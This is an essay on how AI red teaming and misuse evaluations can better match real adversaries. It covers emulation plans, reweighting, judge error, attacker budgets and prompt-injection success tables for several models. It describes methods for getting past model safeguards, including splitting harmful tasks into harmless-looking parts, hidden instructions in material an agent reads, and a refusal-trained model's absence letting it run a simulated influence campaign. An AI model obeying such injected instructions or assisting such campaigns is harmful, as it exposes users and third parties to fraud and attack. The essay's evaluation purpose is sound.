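*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first four rounds of the evaluation, held between 2018 and 2022 with 37 companies. It found that companies' claims of perfect scores often depended on what they counted. For example, the security company CrowdStrike advertised 100 percent coverage of the 20 steps in one round, but MITRE had divided those steps into 174 smaller ones.

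| What is counted for CrowdStrike's product | Result |
|---|---|
| Main steps covered, according to the company | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Smaller steps that the product recorded | 152 of 174 (87%) |
| Smaller steps that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 (37%) |

The company's figure could be literally true if noticing any part of a step counts as covering it, but the 37 percent would matter much more to a defender who relies on alarms.

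The 2022 round included nine protection tests. Between 53 and 95 percent of the products blocked the attack, depending on the test. Four of the tests each used one piece of an attack that the detection test had run as a connected whole. In three of these four, only 55 to 73 percent of the products blocked it. Shen and colleagues think the products struggled because an isolated piece gave them too little context.

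This resembles the problem of recognising a fraud from a single chatbot reply. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the three pieces also used stealthier methods than most of the other attacks, and 91 percent of the products blocked the fourth.

A realistic attack also doesn't guarantee a realistic defence. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who warned that companies claiming scores of 100 percent may have switched on settings no customer would use. Eleven companies took part in the 2025 round, down from 30 in 2022. Microsoft and two other large companies withdrew, citing the resources the evaluations required.

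### How well do professionals stand in for criminals?

The ECB acknowledges that real attackers, unlike its testers, may prepare for months and don't have to respect the law or anyone's privacy while they gather information. Leg-ups make up for some of this, but they can't show whether a real attacker would have found the same information or what that attacker would have done with it.

Criminologists have compared offenders with substitutes more directly, at least for burglary. Nee et al. (2019) asked 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 non-offenders to carry out a mock burglary in a virtual neighbourhood. According to Lab Manager's *Crime Fighting Just Got Easier*, the burglars entered at the back, went quickly upstairs and took small, expensive items such as jewellery and laptops. The other two groups were less selective and spent more time on the ground floor, where there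 was less worth taking.

The other offenders burgled more like the non-offenders than like the burglars, so experience of burglary seems to have mattered more than willingness to commit a crime. If the same is true of hacking, a professional who has spent years breaking into networks might imitate a hacker better than a convicted shoplifter would.

An earlier and apparently small study compared burglars with students in a real house and in a computer mock-up of it. The British Psychological Society reports that the burglars' behaviour varied much less than the students' on almost every measure, and that results in the mock-up were similar to those in the real house. A varied group of stand-ins may therefore try many things that experienced offenders would not bother with.

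But substitutes can be useful for testing a defence. In *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars*, van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues (2020) had 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 students look for a house to burgle in a virtual neighbourhood. The researchers varied whether a resident was absent, present, watching or ready to intervene. The dissertation *Burglary in Virtual Reality*, which covers the same experiment, reports that a resident's presence deterred both groups.

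Students could therefore have shown that this defence works, even though students in the other study were a poor guide to how burglars behave. That would suggest that stand-ins are more reliable for ranking than for coverage. However, all the burglars in the two virtual-neighbourhood studies were in prison, and burglars who avoid getting caught may behave differently. Burgling houses is also very different from attacking computers, so the studies suggest what to look for in red teaming but don't settle how well professionals imitate hackers.

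### Should AI red teams work like security teams?

Sinha and colleagues think AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on traditional security teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component, and the AI papers never described agreeing on scope and rules before testing or attacking the ordinary software around the model.

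Their main argument is that attackers ignore the division between model testing and traditional security testing and use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. The Russian-speaking criminal who stole a vendor's keys through prompt injection is a good example. A team that tested only the model might have reported the injection but missed that it exposed the keys, while a traditional security team might never have tried prompt injection.

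Sinha and colleagues also want AI red teams to adopt security teams' habits, such as keeping written profiles of likely attackers, updating them with new intelligence, and agreeing on procedures for telling affected companies about a weakness. They describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

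Opponents reply that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software. Many of their weaknesses have no known fix, and the field is changing so fast that borrowed rules could hold it back. Some would prefer separate bug bounties and reporting centres for AI. Sinha and colleagues answer that security teams already deal with some unfixable weaknesses by adding layers of defence that make attacks take more resources.

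Sinha and colleagues' case is strong for agents, which combine a model with a lot of ordinary software, but weaker for misuse by paying customers. The dating-app studio did not need to break into anything, so a traditional security team would have had little to test. They accept that AI can cause social harms outside the usual scope of cybersecurity, and suggest bringing in experts such as psychologists. Their position paper doesn't include a trial in which the two kinds of team attack the same system.

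Feffer and colleagues made a related complaint about loosely defined exercises in a 2024 paper. It shares three authors with the later paper, so the two are not independent. The team reviewed six public cases and 104 research papers, and found little agreement on what red teaming is or what an attacker can do. Some researchers assumed that attackers could only type prompts, while others assumed they could tamper with a model's training.

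Feffer and colleagues also found that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would condemn, such as help with phishing or leaks of private information. None of the six public exercises led a developer to withhold a model. They conclude that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

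Even so, they don't dismiss loosely defined exercises. In all six cases, the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Vague instructions may make results hard to interpret, but they also allow discoveries that a plan would rule out.

### MITRE ATLAS

AI emulation plans, like traditional ones, need a shared vocabulary. MITRE ATLAS, the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, is a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, report that the 2023 version sets out 14 attack strategies, mainly from a security researcher's point of view. They consider such catalogues helpful but think they need a clearer account of what each attacker can access.

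Verma and colleagues therefore sort attacks by the access they require, from jailbreaks, which anyone who can type a prompt can try, to attacks on a model's training, which they think are more likely to come from insiders or states. A planner imitating a fraudster with an ordinary subscription can leave out attacks on training. ATLAS may be less helpful for fraud than for prompt injection, because a fraudster often uses a model in the normal way to attack somebody else.

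### A fraud operation as an emulation plan

A model provider could borrow the structure of a TIBER-EU test to imitate, for example, a romance scam group that uses the provider's chatbot to write to victims.

An outside intelligence firm would first use misuse reports, police cases and victims' accounts to describe the group's size, languages, working hours and usual response to a ban. It would also examine what an outsider can learn about the model provider's account checks. The planners would then set flags based on what the group needs. For example, the testers might have to keep up conversations with 50 invented victims for a month, and resume within a week if the model provider closed their accounts.

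The rules would forbid contact with real people and any movement of money. Consenting adults or software would play the victims. A small control team would know which accounts belonged to the testers, but the provider's investigators would not. If the account checks stopped the testers on the first day, the control team could give them working accounts as a leg-up and record the help.

The provider could then borrow the detection levels from MITRE's 2022 evaluation:

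| Detection level | What it would mean for the imitated fraud |
|---|---|
| None | The provider has no record of the activity |
| Telemetry | The messages are in the logs, but no alarm has gone off |
| General | The provider considers the accounts suspicious but doesn't know why or how they operate |
| Tactic | The provider knows that the purpose is fraud |
| Technique | The provider also knows how the fraud works, including how the accounts fit together |

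The provider would learn far more from these levels than from an attack success rate. The attack success rate could be 100 percent simply because the model wrote every message the testers asked for, most of them harmless in themselves. The levels would show whether the provider's investigators understood the scheme on day four, for example, or never noticed it.

Some parts of the method transfer less well. A bank can watch an intruder move through its own systems, but a model provider sees only what the fraudsters type. The fake profiles, phone calls and payments are on other companies' services. A complete emulation would need those companies to take part. Without them, the testers could measure only the provider's share of the defence.

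The test would also need a comparison group of honest accounts with habits similar to the imitated fraudsters', so that the provider could count how many it wrongly flagged. Many honest people use a chatbot to write love letters, and a provider could catch every imitated fraudster by banning everyone who does.

The invented victims are the weakest part of the plan. Volunteers who know about the test can't show whether a message would deceive a lonely stranger, and software is an even worse substitute. The emulation could therefore measure how long the group can keep operating on the provider's service, but not how much money it would steal.

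### What emulation misses

Security teams can only emulate attackers somebody has already described, so their plans have the same gaps as public reports and the ATT&CK catalogue. A plan written from such reports in October 2025 would probably have left out anything like the automated espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed the following month.

The ECB tries to limit this problem by telling testers to combine the methods of several attackers instead of copying old cases. It also lets one of the three scenarios be a "scenario-X", which need not follow any known attacker and can include methods that experts expect to see in future.

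Plans also become outdated. TIBER-EU tests are normally three years apart. If a fifth of attackers' methods changed every year, about half of the methods in a plan would still be current after three years (0.8³ = 0.51). If a fifth changed every three months, only about 7 percent would still be current (0.8¹² = 0.07). These rates are invented, but the second may be closer to the truth for language models because developers change the models and fix known jailbreaks so quickly.

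These exercises are hard to repeat often because they take so long. Intelligence gathering and active testing take at least 16 weeks for one firm, and preparation can add months. By comparison, participants in the 2026 prompt injection contest tested 13 models in three weeks.

Testers who follow a plan may miss what an unguided volunteer would find. For example, a plan based on the jailbreaks that Yu and colleagues had collected would have left out the new approach that some novices came up with in the fake news study.

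## How can evaluations correct for the difference?

An emulation plan takes most of the choices away from the testers. Organisers who would rather keep their volunteers can correct the results afterwards or change parts of the test. The easiest correction uses only arithmetic on the results already collected.

### Reweighting the results

Suppose volunteers spend 80 percent of their attempts trying to get shocking text from a model and 20 percent asking for malware. The attempts at shocking text succeed 2 percent of the time and the requests for malware 10 percent. The overall rate is

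0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

If adversaries have the opposite priorities, the organiser can swap the shares:

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

In the first section's notation, this correction replaces *t*, the testers' mix of attacks, with *a*, the adversaries' mix. It weights each attempt by *a*/*t* for its type of attack, so a malware attempt counts four times as much and an attempt to elicit shocking text counts a quarter as much.

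If no volunteer tried a category, *t* is zero and there are no results to multiply. Suppose a tenth of adversaries' attacks aim at surveillance software, which no volunteer requested, and the rest divide as before. The tested categories contribute 0.9 × 8.4%, or about 7.6 percentage points. The untested tenth could add between 0 and 10 points, so the real rate is between 7.6 and 17.6 percent, a range that only new tests can narrow.

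Reweighting also makes the result less precise. With 1,000 independent attempts, the original 3.6 percent has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. The corrected 8.4 percent has a margin of about 3.3 points, because it depends mostly on the 200 malware attempts.

The adversaries' shares are uncertain too. The best source for cyber misuse is probably the study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues, but it included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The mix also changed between the study's two halves, with attack tool development falling by 12 percent and automated data theft rising by 6.2 percent. An organiser should therefore try several sets of weights. If malware might be from 40 to 90 percent of real attacks, the corrected rate in the example runs from 5.2 to 9.2 percent.

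These corrections assume that volunteers and adversaries behave the same way within each category. A volunteer's one-line request for malware and a criminal's malware project split into fifty small requests would both fall under malware. Narrower categories would separate the two, but would also leave more categories that no volunteer had tried.

Organisers have to prepare for reweighting before the test starts. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't repair a faulty comparison afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. They recommend writing a "probabilistic threat model" in advance that sets out what counts as success, how often each goal should occur, and what the attacker knows and can use. Two success rates can then be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and the test measures both accurately.

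Evaluations can start to correct for the difference by sorting requests by type of harm. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an automated test of two Claude models, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. But the requests have to belong in their categories. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test for forbidden political activity. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The other study had reported a success rate above 80 percent in this category for two OpenAI models. An organiser who gave the category extra weight because propaganda is common in misuse reports would mostly be measuring how readily a model answers borderline or acceptable requests.

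### Correcting for the judge

Reweighting carries the judge's mistakes along with it. If the judge recognises a share *h* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, then

measured rate = *h* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

which rearranges to

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

The first section mentioned two systems that both fail half the time but receive scores of 46 and 60 percent from the same judge. For the first system, *h* is 76 percent and *f* is 16 percent. For the second, *h* is 90 percent and *f* is 30 percent. The formula returns 50 percent for both.

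People have to check a sample of replies to estimate *h* and *f*. When successes are rare, a small error in *f* greatly changes the estimate of the true rate. Suppose the measured rate is 3.6 percent and the judge recognises 90 percent of real successes. The true rate is about 2.9 percent if the judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failures as successes, but about 0.7 percent if it wrongly counts 3 percent.

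An automated judge can get the total number of successes roughly right while misidentifying most of them. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight such judges, OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58 successes among 1,040 replies and a human annotator counted 48, but they agreed on only 13. The tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were replies to requests for misinformation. Giving misinformation more weight would therefore make a model look safer when scored by this tool, whatever the model had written.

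The choice of judge could also change the ranking of the two models. The moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher failure rate, 7.7 percent against 3.5 percent for Llama 2. Another judge gave Llama 2 the higher rate, 4.4 percent against 1.9 percent, although that gap could have been chance. The human annotator found little difference between the two. The cutoff for counting a success also affected the results. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 percent if scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3 percent if only the top score did.

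Wan and colleagues suggest reporting the cutoff, checking the judge against a small labelled sample, and using more than one judge to compare models. Their reference labels came from a single annotator, so the count of 48 isn't perfect either.

### Reporting success against attacker budget

An average success rate can't show how many goals a persistent attacker would achieve, because some goals may be much harder than others, as the 2026 prompt injection contest suggested.

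Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied how random an old Llama model's replies were. The success rate for single attempts stayed near 20 percent under most settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests had at least a small chance of working.

A better report gives the number of attempts on each goal and the share of goals achieved at several budgets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, does part of this for prompt injection. Gray Swan tested the models with 1,804 attacks from its contests:

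| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Even the 1 percent for Fable 5.1 is an average over different uses. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1 percent of the time against agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.3 percent against coding agents, and never against agents with other tools. The 4.1 percent is the relevant figure for a company that wants the model to operate its computers.

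Budgets of 15 attempts are small compared with the 200 in results VentureBeat describes for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8 percent for one attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The single-attempt rate for computer use would have given a poor forecast, since the repeated-attempt formula gives 86 percent after only ten attempts.

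The number of attempts is also only one part of an attacker's budget. Gray Swan attacked coding agents with an automated attacker, then with a stronger version that it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Each had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table shows results without the extra checks for prompt injection:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, earlier attacker | Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker | Scenarios broken, earlier attacker | Scenarios broken, stronger attacker |
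|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 7 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. Reports should describe the attacker's skill, tools and preparation as well as the number of attempts, because readers can't explain such a reversal from the number of attempts alone. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test but says it had an unusual advantage, because Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test.

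Human testers' budgets need the same treatment. According to SC Media, a public bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 involved about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work. It produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal jailbreak, which would work across a whole area of harm. For Fable 5.1, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, roughly half as many as the AI lab described earlier sent while searching for a single weakness in Claude.

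Reporting by budget can't show what would happen beyond the largest budget tested. It also can't help with a goal that nobody attempted.

### Adding expertise and goals

To fill an empty category, an organiser has to find people who can attack it competently. For a test of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute assembled a team with expertise in AI red teaming and biosecurity. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. Few adversaries would have such access, so it is best treated like a leg-up in a bank test.

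Organisers can base testers' goals on cases of misuse. In one of Anthropic's tests, a version of the model without its usual training to refuse had to run a political influence campaign for several simulated weeks. It had tools for creating accounts and posting, and faced bans and limits on its activity. At the highest difficulty, it scored 29.5 out of 32 for discouraging people from voting and 28.5 for inflaming social divisions. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and Claude simulated the campaign's targets.

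The ordinary version of the model refused both tasks, which openly violated the rules. This is only mildly reassuring, since the people in misuse reports often hide what they want. An organiser should therefore tell the testers the goal and let them decide what to tell the model.

Requests that revealed the objective failed, so Trajectory Labs' testers divided the work into parts that looked defensive or educational. In four sessions they got a working attack on a known software flaw, each time with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well alone. Organisers can check such an expectation by giving the weaker model the same task without help.

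Judging how much an attacker would gain also requires experts. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily someone could discover the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell flaw could have been serious in 2021, but it would get the lowest rating today because scanners now detect that flaw.

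With the scale, a useless trick and a dangerous one would no longer count as equal successes in a contest. But the developer has an interest in low ratings, so outside experts should do at least some of the rating.

Assigned goals can also narrow a test, since testers tend to look where organisers point them. An organiser could assign goals to most of the testers and let the rest attack whatever they like.

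### Testing the whole service

Many published tests measure a model with some of its protections switched off. With no product instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.7 percent of harmful requests. On Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.5 percent. The share of harmful replies was about eleven times as high without product instructions. Neither test included the company's live monitoring or its later investigations.

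The gap was just as clear in a test of prompt injection through web pages. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios without extra safeguards and in none with the strongest safeguards on. Anthropic points out that the product it tested has no unprotected version.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker and no extra checks, this happened to about 64 percent of requests. Attacks succeeded only against the older model, with no successes in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A filter meant to prevent one kind of misuse had made the service more vulnerable to another kind of attack. Separate tests of the model and the filter could easily have missed this.

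Account checks are harder to test. OpenAI's defence for its Astra model combines refusals, filters, later detection and information from several conversations. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as high risk. The refusal rate doesn't show how soon the company would flag an adversary, or whether the same person could return as an apparently low-risk customer.

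An exercise like the imitated romance scam in the previous section could answer both questions. One simple measure is

share of time active = days before a ban / (days before a ban + days until return)

If investigators take five days to ban a group and it returns two days after each ban, it is active 71 percent of the time. Banning it after one day would cut this to 33 percent. Delaying its return to ten days after each ban would have the same effect. A provider that counts only bans would miss the value of making it harder for groups to return.

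Tests of a whole service are slow and expensive, and they can't always show which part failed. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI switched some off so the team could examine others separately. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a provider still needs a test with every safeguard on.

Even that test may miss some routes into the service. Under one plan for protecting its more dangerous models, Anthropic exempts some users from the usual filters. Testers with ordinary accounts wouldn't find out how easily an adversary could get an exemption.

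### Checking predictions against later misuse

If a test is supposed to predict misuse, its organisers can write down the prediction before release and check it later. They would name the expected kinds of misuse, give each a probability and set a deadline. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a company gives an 80 percent chance to misuse for phishing, 30 percent to a surveillance project and 10 percent to an automated extortion campaign. Six months later it has found the phishing and the extortion, but no surveillance. The score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 3, or 0.31. Someone who said 50 percent for everything would have scored 0.25. (Three forecasts are far too few for a firm verdict on the company's tests.)

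There seem to be no published examples of this procedure for language models, but some existing expectations could easily be turned into forecasts. Guru and colleagues expect attackers to keep moving towards work inside victims' networks if the current trend continues. A testable forecast would be that more than 10 percent of accounts in the next comparable sample will use Claude to move between a victim's computers, up from 6.5 percent.

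The closest real case is probably Claude Fable 5. Its bug bounty had found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. Within days of the launch on June 9, 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

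According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass was minor. All eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests, and it restored access on July 1. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by then, and in September Anthropic still had no evidence of one at the highest level of its severity scale.

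SecurityWeek reports that a researcher shared examples of supposedly dangerous Fable 5 output. Anthropic concluded that some had not come from the model and that the others contained only public information. It also reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content.

So far, this fits what the bug bounty suggested. But the bounty set no probabilities or deadline, Anthropic itself judged how serious the later findings were, and the Amazon researchers were testers rather than adversaries. The public also had only about three days with the model before the suspension, so the lack of a universal jailbreak by the end of June is weak evidence about real attackers.

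Scoring a company's forecasts treats undetected misuse as misuse that didn't happen, so a company that predicts little misuse could improve its score by investigating less. It should therefore commit to its detection methods in advance and let an outside body do the scoring. Forecasts should cover attempts as well as successes, because if a company predicts a kind of misuse and then prevents it, a forecast of successes alone would look wrong.

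### Costs and risks

The more closely volunteers imitate adversaries, the more legal protection they need. A tester who poses as a fraudster on an ordinary account breaks the provider's rules and might trigger a report to the police. The provider should promise in writing not to ban or sue testers who stay within agreed limits, and keep a record that quickly identifies them. The provider can't authorize attacks on other companies. Anthropic accepts reports of suspected hacking jailbreaks through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, but accepting reports does not by itself promise testers legal protection.

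Testing can also hurt the people who do it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red teaming with content moderation, which has caused lasting trauma in some workers. Red teamers also have the strain of inventing harmful material themselves. Someone who spends days thinking like a harasser may suffer "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values. Little research has examined how often this happens to red teamers, and the essay relies largely on studies of similar work.

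Gillespie and colleagues list protections such as warnings, breaks and a free choice of topics. Volunteers get only what the organisers provide, and confidentiality agreements can stop workers from speaking about bad conditions. At one event, nobody used the on-call therapists, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe, but people may avoid therapists because of stigma or because they don't know help is available.

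Letting testers choose their topics conflicts with assigning them goals from misuse cases. An organiser who needs 500 more attempts on a distressing subject could offer the work only to people who agree to it in advance, let them stop without losing pay, and use automated attackers for the repetitive part. If this yields fewer than 500 attempts, accepting a wider margin of error is better than pressing someone to continue.

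Reweighting and scoring also depend on misuse data that companies have reasons to withhold. Detailed cases could expose users' private information or teach attackers how to avoid detection. A company could publish only the share of misuse in each category, with a range for each. It could also give its forecasts to a government institute before release. This seems feasible, since Anthropic has already promised its government partners early access to some models and advance copies of its threat reports.

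The last danger is that developers test only against past attacks. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Opus 5's rise from 2.7 to 90.9 percent shows how large the error can be. OpenAI sensibly retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier periods and also runs new automated attackers. Misuse data can show which old attack goals to keep testing, but developers should always spend some of the budget on attacks nobody has seen.

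### A template for reporting results

Evaluators can briefly state which adversaries a result covers. The example uses Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker, this time with the extra prompt injection checks switched on.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Service and date | Claude Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, September 2026, with checks for prompt injection and an older model answering blocked requests |
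| Goal and meaning of success | The agent follows an instruction hidden in material it reads |
| Attacker | An automated attacker trained on the test scenarios |
| Budget | 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios |
| Result | 12.8% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 36 scenarios |
| Adversaries covered | Someone who can practise on a close copy of the target and try again freely |
| Adversaries not covered | Outsiders who don't know the target, attackers whom repeated attempts would expose, and customers who misuse the agent themselves |
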